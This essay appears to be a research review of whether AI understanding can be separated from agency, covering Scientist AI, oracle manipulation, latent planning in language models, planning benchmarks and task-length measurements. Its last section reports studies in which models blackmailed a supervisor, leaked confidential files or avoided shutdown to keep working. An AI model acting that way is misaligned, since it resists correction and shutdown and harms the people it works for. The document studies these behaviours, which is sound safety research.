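Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2021 about whether training was likely to produce a system that models the world well without seeking power. Ngo thought AI could become far better than people at understanding the world while being less agentic, meaning it would have weaker large-scale motivations and less ability to pursue them for long. Running a company takes long-term memory, motivation and coherence over months. A system that only answers questions gains little from any of these, so training it to answer questions would do little to build them.

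Ngo imagined an AI trained on scientific experiments that last a few hours or days. It might be superb at finding patterns in the data, but after running for a month it would have forgotten what it was doing. He also doubted that an AI would develop self-awareness without strong pressure from training, even though nearly every organism models itself. A system has much less use for a model of itself when reading results from a particle collider than when steering a body.

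Yudkowsky replied that understanding and agency draw on the same problem-solving patterns. When people prove theorems, they reuse reasoning that evolved for chipping handaxes and dealing with each other. They also pursue goals within mathematics, proving one result in order to prove another. He compared this to training an AI to drive red cars. The AI might never drive a blue car, and its developers might even get it to refuse. But they couldn't make it very good at driving red cars and unable to drive blue ones, because the two skills are nearly identical.

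The analogy makes Yudkowsky's claim clear but doesn't support it much, because the colour of a car obviously makes no difference to driving. The two men disagreed about whether science and gaining power are that similar. Ngo pointed out that people who don't know how human abilities work will tend to treat them as a single ability. Yudkowsky agreed, adding that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would expect anything that could see to hear as well.

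Yudkowsky had better evidence that limits on memory might not last. He recalled a language model that had been trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) but could handle about 4,000. But even if he was right about the shared patterns, they would only give an AI the *ability* to pursue power, which it might never use.

### What the proofs of 2026 show

Yudkowsky made an exception for theorems. He thought a "shallow" mind might prove one slightly beyond human reach by memorising a great many proof patterns and searching deeply, without understanding mathematics as people do. It would need an outer program to direct the search, like the one in AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, but that program might not have to model itself.

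He did not extend this to science in general. A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. A scientist also has to form hypotheses about the real world and think up experiments to test them, which is a kind of planning. He thought that analysing data others had collected was more dangerous than mathematics but perhaps less dangerous than active science.

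AI has since solved some very hard mathematical problems. Besides the proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, AIAIAI.FYI's *Research*, a page of news summaries, lists OpenAI's disproof in November 2026 of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many edges one may have to follow between two corners of a many-sided shape. These results show that AI can do extraordinary mathematics before any AI takeover, which both men had thought possible.

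But Claude is a general-purpose model, so its proof doesn't show that a mathematical mind can exist without agency. Claude's skill as a coding agent is also weak evidence for the red-car analogy. If the analogy held, a second ability would appear without training for it, but Anthropic trained Claude to work as a coding agent too. A better test would be to train a system on mathematics alone until it could produce such proofs, and then see how quickly it learned to run a business.

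### Scientist AI

The most developed proposal for separating understanding from agency comes from a team led by Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call their design *Scientist AI*. It has two parts. A world model generates theories of what causes what and weighs them against the data. An inference machine, which is a neural network, then estimates the probability that *Y* is the answer to a question *X*. Ideally, the two would compute

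$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\,P(T \mid D), \qquad P(T \mid D) \propto 2^{-\ell(T)}\,P(D \mid T)$$

where *D* is the data and *T* is a theory that takes ℓ bits to write down. A theory gets more weight if it is short and if it makes the data likely. If two theories have equal weight, and one gives a drug an 80% chance of causing harm while the other gives it no chance, the answer is 40%. The system doesn't simply pick one theory and trust it.

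Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, *affordances* (the range of things a system can do) and goal-directedness, which they define as preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. They argue that an AI needs all three to be dangerous. Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, with few affordances and no goals. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) state the principle behind this design, that understanding of any depth can be separated from preferences about how the world goes.

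LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build Scientist AI, intends the system's lack of goals to come from its training. Companies train assistants to please people, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that this teaches models to "care" about the consequences of what they write. Scientist AI's predictor would instead learn only to explain a fixed set of data, so nothing that happened after someone read an answer could affect the training. Each question would have one correct probability, which would leave no room to choose an answer for its effects. The predictor would also keep no memory from one question to the next.

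Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn this into a formal argument. They consider harms that would take many coordinated false answers to bring about, and call a predictor dangerous if it would be too likely to cause such a harm even with a safety filter on its answers. They prove that

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

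Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of performance on the training objective, before training favours some over others. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. With invented values of one in a billion for *R* and 1,000 for *C*, the chance would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality, but they only argue that *C* and *R* are small. A small *R* is not enough by itself. Networks that plan are presumably a tiny share of possible Sokoban networks, but training produced them because planning helped to solve the puzzles. The argument therefore depends mostly on training not favouring coordinated dishonesty in the same way. They also measure safety by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the data, so their argument doesn't cover dangers that the data don't reveal.

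So far Scientist AI is mainly a design. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that turns raw text into training data but gives no finished procedure. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They will start as guardrails, which estimate the chance that another AI's action would cause harm and block the action if that chance is too high. Nobody yet knows whether such a predictor can match the abilities of the best language models.

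### A user can put the predictor in a loop

A user could ask the predictor what an agent would do next to reach some goal, take that action, report what happened and ask again. Bengio and colleagues accept in their 2025 paper that this would turn Scientist AI into an agent.

Yudkowsky had made a similar point about a system that plans only for imaginary situations. If somebody describes the real situation to it, its plans become dangerous, even though nothing inside it has changed. He concluded that the danger had always been in "the structure of planning", not in whether the system cared about reality. Scientist AI is a step further from danger than that system because it estimates probabilities instead of selecting plans. But a short program could query it about a thousand plans and pick the one most likely to succeed.

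The proposed defence is a second copy of the predictor, which checks questions and answers and withholds any answer that is too likely to lead to harm. This check has to cover whole courses of action as well as single steps. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, every step might pass, but a thousand steps would have a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster. A user who controls the system could remove the check, so Bengio and colleagues also call for laws and treaties.

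The formal safety argument doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero wants to build such agents, and its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes this as current research. The part that acts would be separate code that people can inspect. This would make the system's goal easier to see, but power can still be useful for even a visible goal, such as delivering every parcel on time.

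### Predictions can change what they predict

Suppose a forecaster publishes an estimate of the chance that a bank will fail. If it publishes 10%, customers stay calm and the chance of failure is 10%. If it publishes 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 99%. Either forecast matches the true chance once published. The average squared error of a forecast *p* that matches the true chance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for the 10% forecast and about 0.01 for the 99% forecast. A forecaster that chose its forecast to minimise this error would therefore publish 99% and start the bank run.

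Researchers call an AI that only answers questions an *oracle*. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed two designs meant to remove its reason to manipulate people. In the *counterfactual oracle*, a random event sometimes erases an answer before anyone reads it, and the oracle earns reward only for the accuracy of erased answers. It therefore does best by answering as if nobody will read the answer. The *low-bandwidth oracle* can choose only from a short list of answers, which leaves little room for manipulation.

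Scientist AI can use the counterfactual idea without rewards. A user could ask how likely the bank is to fail *if nobody sees the forecast*. The answer can't make itself come true, but it may be wrong if people do see it. Also, if the data rule out the imagined situation, the conditional probability is undefined, as it was for the agent that already knew it would take the $5. Any answer is then allowed, including a manipulative one.

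The 2026 paper has another solution. The predictor estimates what would happen after each possible forecast, and separate code then searches for forecasts that would come true. If there are several, the code picks one using a rule that people can inspect. In the bank example, a sensible rule would pick 10%. This choice still requires a preference about what happens to the bank, but that preference is in the rule instead of the predictor.

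Preferences could still return slowly if developers chose between versions of the predictor by how well their forecasts turned out in use. Bengio and colleagues forbid this, though they allow the results of past forecasts to enter the data for a later training run. A company may find the rule difficult to follow, because it would naturally want to keep the version with the best record.

### A predictor may simulate agents that plan

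A predictor of human text can end up writing the next move of a scheming character, such as a courtier plotting to take the throne. Evan Hubinger and colleagues examined this problem in a 2023 study of *conditioning predictive models*, which means treating a language model as a predictor and describing a situation in which an accurate prediction would be useful. For example, a researcher might ask for the text of an important paper on AI safety from ten years in the future. But by then the most likely author might be an AI with hostile goals, and an accurate predictor would write what that AI would write. One remedy is to describe situations in which the author is almost certainly human.

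Scientist AI is supposed to avoid the problem by keeping claims separate from facts. If someone writes on a website that the Earth is flat, the training data record that the person wrote it, and the system treats the truth of the claim as a separate variable and estimates its probability. The system can then use the goals in a text as evidence about its author, and has no reason to adopt them. But outside mathematics and formal science, most writing consists of claims. Bengio and colleagues assume that the system will learn to answer questions about facts in areas where it has seen almost nothing but claims, and they say that this needs testing.

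An agent could also be hidden in one of the system's theories, or in the network itself. The 2025 paper argues that this is unlikely because a theory with secret goals needs a longer description, and ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less probable at the outset. Planning a takeover would also use computing power that the network needs for its predictions.

This is a good argument against an agent that contributes nothing to prediction, but some planning does contribute. To predict a chess grandmaster's next move, a network may have to search for a good move itself, so a very capable predictor will probably contain planning. In the chess case, the planning serves the grandmaster's goals and affects the system's answer only by making it accurate. The danger would come from a planning process that chose the system's answers for their effects. The formal argument implies that such a process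 is unlikely, but Bengio and colleagues concede that it could in principle exist undetected in parts of the network that its explanations never reveal.

### Choosing what to find out

Yudkowsky's point about experiments is harder to answer, because a scientist has to decide what to investigate. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose to choose experiments by *information gain*, the amount by which a result is expected to reduce uncertainty about which theory is true:

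$$\text{gain} = H(T) - \mathbb{E}[H(T \mid \text{result})]$$

Here *H* measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose two theories are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. If one gives a 90% chance of a positive result and the other gives 10%, the experiment removes about 0.53 bits of that uncertainty on average. If both predict the same result, it removes none. To estimate this reduction, the system picks a theory, simulates the experiment as if that theory were true, and repeats this many times. A generator then proposes informative experiments more often than uninformative ones, a guardrail removes the dangerous ones, and people carry out the rest.

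This largely supports Yudkowsky's point, because simulating experiments and favouring those with high scores is close to planning. Experiments that involve gaining power can also score higher, because a trial with more patients usually provides more information, and controlling more hospitals would provide more patients. Bengio and colleagues recognise that the system might propose tampering with its sources of information, and suggest excluding such experiments.

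Scoring each experiment separately also helps. A system that did so would gain nothing by acquiring a laboratory now to run better experiments next year, unless acquiring the laboratory was itself on its list of possible experiments. Scientist AI's choice of what to think about is limited in a similar way. One part of it suggests arguments, such as a sketch of a proof, but only to improve the answer to the current question.

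### The loop, the goal and the horizon

Scientist AI and AIXI both favour short theories that fit the data, but AIXI also adds up future rewards and takes the action with the highest total. Comparing the two lets us ask which of these additions turns prediction into power-seeking.

Suppose a laboratory can either test 10 samples a day or spend three days taking over its neighbour's equipment and then test 50 a day. An accurate predictor forecasts the results of both plans, and the table shows what happens when different programs use its forecasts.

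| What the program does | Result |
|---|---|
| Prints the forecasts | Nothing, unless a reader acts on them |
| Updates the forecasts every day in a loop | Nothing, unless a reader acts on them |
| Chooses a plan by tossing a coin | Takes the equipment half the time, whether or not it is useful |
| Chooses the plan with more samples after 3 days | Leaves the equipment alone (30 samples against 0) |
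| Chooses the plan with more samples after 30 days | Takes the equipment (1,350 samples against 300) |

Repeatedly observing the world and updating a model of it does not by itself make a system seek power. Weather services update their forecasts all day without trying to control anything. This loop does make a planner more dangerous, because the planner can notice that a plan is failing and try another. But a plan can be dangerous without the loop, since a person could seize equipment by following a single printed plan.

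Instrumental power-seeking can arise when something chooses between plans by how well their predicted results serve a goal. The goal can be as harmless as testing more samples. In this example, taking the equipment serves that goal better only if results are counted over more than 3.75 days. A user can supply the goal from outside the predictor, or training can introduce it by rewarding answers for their effects.

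## How language models plan

A language model writes one token at a time, passing information once through a fixed stack of layers for each token. It then reads the new token along with the earlier text when it writes the next one. The model can therefore plan in two ways. It can hold a plan only in the network's activations, which is called latent planning, or it can use written planning, where it puts steps into words, reads them back and builds on them.

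The latent plans that researchers have found in language models cover a few words, or at most a line of verse, while written plans can guide hours of work. People can also read written plans directly, without the special tools needed to find latent ones.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Rhyming couplets are a good test of latent planning because the last word has to rhyme and the rest of the line has to lead sensibly to it. A model could choose the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, or choose it first and write towards it.

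In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) expected Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model, to improvise. They gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and it answered "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out how it produced this line, they built a replacement model, an imitation of the network in which 30 million *features* replace the neurons. A feature is usually active for one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound, so researchers can trace which features lead to which words.

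Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues then changed the activations in the original network. When they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the model became much more likely to end the line with "green". The same change at any other token had no effect on the last word.

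The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like", since a comparison is one way to get from hunger to a rabbit. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features, the model used wording that led up to "habit" instead. In another poem, about moonlight, the model normally wrote about a peaceful night. When they added "rabbit" as the planned word, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". They tried adding a planned word in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

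This is strong evidence that the model had a target and worked back from it. It is weaker evidence of planning in the strict sense, which involves comparing outcomes. Two candidate words were active together, but that doesn't show that the network worked out where each would lead and picked the better one. The same doubt applies to the Sokoban networks.

The experiment also doesn't show how common latent planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed such features in the other poems or the model sometimes didn't plan. They also say that the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published cases are successes.

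### "An accountant"

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a model engages in latent planning only if it contains a representation of a future word or concept. This representation must cause the model to produce that word or concept later, which they call *forward planning*, and to write a context that suits it, which they call *backward planning*.

Each requirement excludes something that could be mistaken for planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a researcher could predict its tenth number from its activations, even though it has planned nothing. A model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and that representation may later cause it to write "Austin". But the model would have written "is" after "Texas" whatever the capital was, so it hasn't worked backwards from its target.

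Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, which anyone can download. The models range from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One test asks a model to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an" only because "accountant" comes after it.

All five models did well when the correct article was "a", which is more common. When it was "an", the two smallest models wrote "a" every time, and only the largest was right more than 80% of the time. In a similar test about five dogs, four of which leave, some of the smaller models could work out that one dog remained but still wrote "there are". Their errors therefore didn't come simply from failing to work out the answer.

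Next, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features that represent the planned word and changed them. Setting the "accountant" features to zero made models less likely to write "an". In cases that a model had got wrong, multiplying the features by five made the right answer much more likely. This also worked in the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, so they seem to have a weak version of the same mechanism.

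The "accountant" features might directly make the word "an" more likely, without acting through other features. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen held all other features fixed while changing these, and the effect became much weaker. Much of the influence must therefore pass through other features, including some that deal with the choice between "a" and "an".

The planning described so far covers only two words. To test planning over a longer span, Hanna and Ameisen used the opening lines of 985 couplets. The largest model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time, but it showed little sign of planning when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that represent an approaching line ending became active, and the model then retrieved the rhyme sound from the end of the first line.

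When the researchers swapped one rhyme sound for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so they were planning forwards. The models did little backward planning, since the wording they produced under the new rhyme's influence made them no more likely to reach that rhyme than their original wording did.

Hanna and Ameisen found some signs of planning over a phrase. They identified features for particular upcoming words and activated them while the models continued short children's stories. The larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that fitted the word, such as "in the night". But this depended on how strongly they activated the features, and such features appeared in only a small minority of the couplets.

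Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models learn to plan piecemeal. A model acquires one mechanism for choosing articles and another for rhymes, depending on how common each task is in its training and how much capacity the network has. Evidence of latent planning on one task, such as preparing for the word "accountant" when choosing between "a" and "an", is therefore poor evidence of latent planning on another.

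### A rhyme that the model could use but doesn't

A linear probe can detect information in a network that the network never uses. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that this often happens with rhymes. They studied fourteen models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme much better from the activations at the line break than from those at the next token. This gap grew with model size.

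To find out whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui ran each model on pairs of almost identical lines, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". They copied the activations at a single token from the "fear" run into the "fright" run. If the next line rhymed with "fear", the model must have been relying on what was stored at that token. The table shows how often the rhyme changed.

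| Model | Copied at the last word of the line | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 12 billion parameters | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Only the Gemma model with 27 billion parameters used the rhyme information at the line break. The others took it from the rhyme word itself when they needed it. Someone who relied on the probe alone would have concluded that the largest Qwen and Llama models planned too.

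In the Gemma model, Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five *attention heads*, parts of the network that move information between tokens. Altering only what these five heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break had about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the single layer where that worked best.

The 70-billion-parameter model did less of this than the Gemma model, which is less than half its size, so size alone doesn't produce a plan. Ma and Rui don't know what is different about the Gemma model. They used only five pairs of lines and one kind of task. They measured whether the rhyme changed but not whether the model wrote towards it, so even the Gemma result meets only the first half of Hanna and Ameisen's definition.

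### Plans that change on the way

A model may also begin with one plan and end up following another. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) had two small models guess the heights of randomly chosen British adults, 60 guesses in a row. The researchers tried to predict later guesses from the activations at each point, and their predictions got much worse the further ahead they looked.

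They then fixed the distance at eight tokens, or just under three guesses, and found that the predictions improved as the list grew. By the end, the activations accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in one model's later guesses and almost all of it in the other's.

Yan and colleagues think this happens because text written by people differs subtly from a model's own writing, which makes it slightly unfamiliar to the model. The model therefore starts with an uncertain plan, based mostly on general expectations, and revises it as it adds more of its own words. These revisions make an early plan a poor guide to later words.

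In a test of this idea, two models were given 64 random numbers from a bell curve and asked for more. When the curve's average was 10, the first number Llama-3.1-8B added averaged −1.9 after the random list and 9.4 after a list it had written itself. That fits the theory, but other results fit less well. When the average was −30, continuing its own list made Llama slightly less accurate, and the differences for the other model, from the Qwen family, were small enough to be chance.

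The height experiment also doesn't meet Hanna and Ameisen's standard, because Yan and colleagues read the activations but didn't change them. The models always output the most likely next token, which can produce a repetitive pattern. Later numbers in such a pattern would be easy to predict without any plan, as in the 0, 2, 4, 6 example.

### Why latent plans are short

Early in training, a language model mostly learns to predict the next token in existing text, which does little to reward looking ahead. If the model doesn't anticipate "accountant" and predicts "a" instead of "an", its loss on that token rises slightly. The training text then supplies the correct "an", so the mistake doesn't make the following word harder to predict. Hanna and Ameisen suggest, but didn't test, that reinforcement learning on a model's own output could create more pressure to plan, since the model would have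 to continue from its own mistakes.

*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann et al., 2026) shows that a different kind of training can lengthen latent planning. Its example is a small Sudoku in which each row, column and block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. Judging by its own row and column, the first blank could be 1 or 3. A later blank can only be 3, so the first must be 1. A model that has to fill in the first blank before considering the later one can only guess.

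Before writing anything, the network runs several steps ahead by feeding its internal state back in as input. Training compares each hidden step with the token that actually comes at that point. A control model was trained with blank "pause" tokens, which allow extra computation but give no practice in looking ahead.

| Training | Small Sudoku | Full Sudoku | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78% | 12.5% | 18.5% |
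| With pause tokens | 86% | 12.5% | 19.5% |
| With looking ahead | 93.5% | 35.5% | 21.5% |

The pause tokens didn't help on the full Sudoku, so the gain must come from more than extra computation. The improvement on mazes was slight, but the results suggest that latent plans are short partly because of how developers train models, and that developers could make these plans longer.

### "Language models can't plan"

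Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, was for several years the best-known critic of the claim that language models can plan. One of his arguments was that a model spends the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question, while planning problems differ enormously in how much search they need. He concluded that the model can't be searching, so it must be retrieving something that resembles plans in its training data. In a 2024 paper, "LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks", he and his colleagues proposed that language models should suggest plans and that separate programs should check them.

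Much of the evidence came from PlanBench, a set of tests that Karthik Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues introduced in 2022. Its main puzzle is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks, one block at a time. Even small cases require some foresight. Suppose block C is on A, B is on the table next to them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Putting B on C straight away achieves half of the goal, but it buries A under two blocks, so the robot will have to undo the move. The robot should start by putting C on the table.

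PlanBench also includes a disguised version, in which unrelated words replace the names of the actions and conditions, so that the robot "attacks" an object instead of picking up a block. The rules and solutions stay the same. A classical planner, a program that searches systematically through the possible actions, is unaffected because it doesn't use the meanings of the names. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary puzzles and fewer than 5% of the disguised ones, which supported Kambhampati's view that the model was relying on familiar patterns.

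The argument about computation became much weaker in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1. This model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so it can use more tokens on a harder problem. Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati tested it that month. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of longer puzzles that needed 20 to 40 steps.

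A year later, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp compared three newer models with LAMA, a strong classical planner, in "The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models". They used problems of the kind set in international planning competitions. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA. When the researchers disguised the names in the problems, all three language models did worse, though the drop was smaller than in earlier studies.

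The claim that language models lack the ability to plan is therefore out of date. But disguising the wording still affected their performance in 2025, even though the underlying search problem stayed the same. The models evidently relied partly on what the words suggested, as people probably would too. This might help them in an office, where words are usually a good guide to what things do, and hurt them in an unfamiliar system with misleading labels.

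A written plan also isn't a complete record of how a model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found two parallel processes. One estimated the sum and the other worked out that its last digit was 5. When they asked the model how it had found the answer, it instead described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. A plan written before a hard task is likely to be a better guide than this after-the-fact explanation, because the model needs the text to store intermediate results. It may not need the text for an easy task.

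### Good directions from a bad map

A plan is only as good as the planner's predictions of what each step will do. People usually judge a model's predictions by how often they are right, but a model can be right very often and still have a badly wrong picture of what it is predicting.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed this in "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" (2024). They trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly every turn the networks proposed was legal. Anyone who knows the streets knows that two routes to the same junction leave a driver with the same choice of turns, but the networks often treated such routes differently. When the researchers drew the street map that best fitted the networks' directions, it had streets that don't exist, including flyovers above other streets.

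The faulty map did little harm as long as the ride went as expected. When Vafa and colleagues forced detours on about one turn in a hundred, one network went from completing nearly every ride to completing about two-thirds. Another network, trained on random wandering instead of sensible routes, did much better, presumably because it had learned more about less-travelled roads.

These results fit Richens and Everitt's theorem, which applies to agents that keep performing well when their world changes. The taxi network didn't, so the theorem doesn't imply that it had an accurate model. Vafa and colleagues found similar incoherence in language models solving logic puzzles.

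Vafa and colleagues' 2025 paper, "What Has a Foundation Model Found?", tested whether a network that predicts the orbits of planets has learned the law of gravity. The network predicted orbits very well, but when the researchers trained it further to estimate the forces between bodies, its estimates implied a law that made no physical sense and changed with the sample of data. The network seemed to be using shortcuts that worked for predicting orbits but not for anything else.

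Other networks have learned the structure behind their data. Ma and Rui cite two studies of the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network on sequences of moves and found that it had learned to represent the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) then showed that changing this representation changed the network's behaviour. A network can therefore learn a world model through prediction, but good predictions don't prove that it has learned one.

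This matters more for plans that allow for things going wrong. A model doing a task in the usual way needs to know only what usually happens, but Levinstein and Rushing's traveller, who takes taxi money in case the bus breaks down, also has to know what to expect if it does. The taxi network was weakest in such cases. Vafa's studies used small, specially trained networks and language models from 2025 or earlier, so we can't tell from them how far the same is true of current models.

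### How long a task can models complete?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. The length of a task is the time people take to do it, and a model's score is the length at which it succeeds half of the time. METR calls this score a "time horizon", but "task length" is a less confusing name, because the score does not measure how far in the future an outcome can be and still affect the model's choices.

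In METR's original chart, the length of tasks that the leading models could complete doubled every four months, an eightfold increase each year. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that equal multiples of task length don't represent equal progress. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes are nearly as hard for an AI as tasks that take 30. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

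In November 2026, METR updated its tests to include more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

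Models have improved even on these tasks. METR rated the evaluations designed by newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has seen a similar gap, with its models doing worse on real tasks set by its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original tests.

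METR's tests of individual models support the same conclusion. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. But on an open-ended research task, it judged poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. METR thought the model probably could not carry out research projects of several weeks fully and reliably. By September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step beyond Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, on checkable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

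The research group Epoch AI tested models on work that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

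A model can plan badly by settling for its first idea without comparing it with others, or by choosing poor measures of success, as Claude Mythos 5 did on its research task. With poor measures, a model will score its options badly however many it considers. In coding, an automatic test can do much of the scoring because it shows at once whether the program works, so a model can try something, see it fail and try something else. Researchers have no similar test for which of two projects will turn out to matter. So there is stronger evidence that models can find and carry out long sequences of steps than that they can judge which long-term plan is best.

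### Long tasks and distant goals

Models can get better at long tasks just by making fewer mistakes, so a model that completes a week's work need not have goals about what happens a week from now. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. If it improves to 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing one of 693 steps, which is ten times as long, even though it plans no further ahead.

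The structure of a task can also replace foresight. Converting 1,000 files from one programming language to another would take a person weeks, but a coding agent could do it by working through a list, converting one file at a time, running the tests and crossing the file off. The agent would need to consider only the current file, because the list, which a user may have written, shows what remains to be done. Dreamer 4 also completed its long Minecraft task without looking ahead as far as the end.

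A more informative test would let the agent accept an early delay in order to finish sooner. Suppose the conversion takes ten hours, but the agent could first spend two hours building a tool that halves the conversion time for all the files, reducing the total to seven hours. An agent that compared plans by how much it got done in the first two hours would never build the tool, while one that considered the whole job would. An experimenter could estimate how far ahead the agent looks by varying how long the tool takes to save the time spent building it.

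Even an agent that passed this test might have a time horizon of only ten hours and want nothing after the last file was done. To show a goal that outlasts the task, it would have to give up something during the task for a benefit that comes only afterwards. If it built a tool for future projects, though, it might simply be copying good engineers, who often do the same. The evidence for a long-range goal would be stronger if the agent built such tools only when they were likely to be useful later, and found other ways to prepare when tools were no help.

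## Whether power-seeking in language models follows planning, knowledge or motivation

Experimenters test a language model for power-seeking by putting it in an invented situation where gaining or keeping power would help with its job, and counting how often it takes the opportunity. In an early example, MACHIAVELLI (2023), Alexander Pan and colleagues had AI agents play 134 text adventure games and scored how much power the agents gained and how much harm they did. Newer tests give the model tools, files and a task. The models in these tests can all plan to some extent and know what a shutdown is, so most experiments vary only the instructions or what the model learns about its situation.

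### Blackmail in an invented company

In a test Anthropic published in 2025, Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown, as Thorstad recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues then tested 16 models from several developers in similar situations. VentureBeat reported that leading models resorted to blackmail 65% to 96% of the time when they faced both a threat of replacement and a conflict between their assigned goal and the company's plans.

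Lynch and colleagues also separated the threat of replacement, which is information given to the model, from the goal conflict, which affects its motivation. In a companion test where models could leak confidential documents, many did so when their goal conflicted with the company's new direction, even if nobody planned to replace them. With neither a conflict nor a threat, they leaked almost nothing. In the blackmail test, a threat of replacement alone led many models to blackmail, even when the newer model would have the same goal.

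That last result is hard to explain as a means to the goal, because the newer model would pursue the goal just as well. The models may have put some value on their own survival, imitated a frightened employee, or failed to think the matter through. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't vary the models' training or planning ability.

### Staying on to finish the job

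Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. A user instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate also fell to 2%.

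The most capable models resisted most, as the planning view predicts. But a change of wording removed nearly all the resistance without changing the models' abilities.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* reports a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs per condition:

| Condition | Runs in which the model shut down at once |
|---|---|
| A shutdown notice arrives in the middle of the task | 7% |
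| The instructions also warn of the notice and require the model to comply | 84% |
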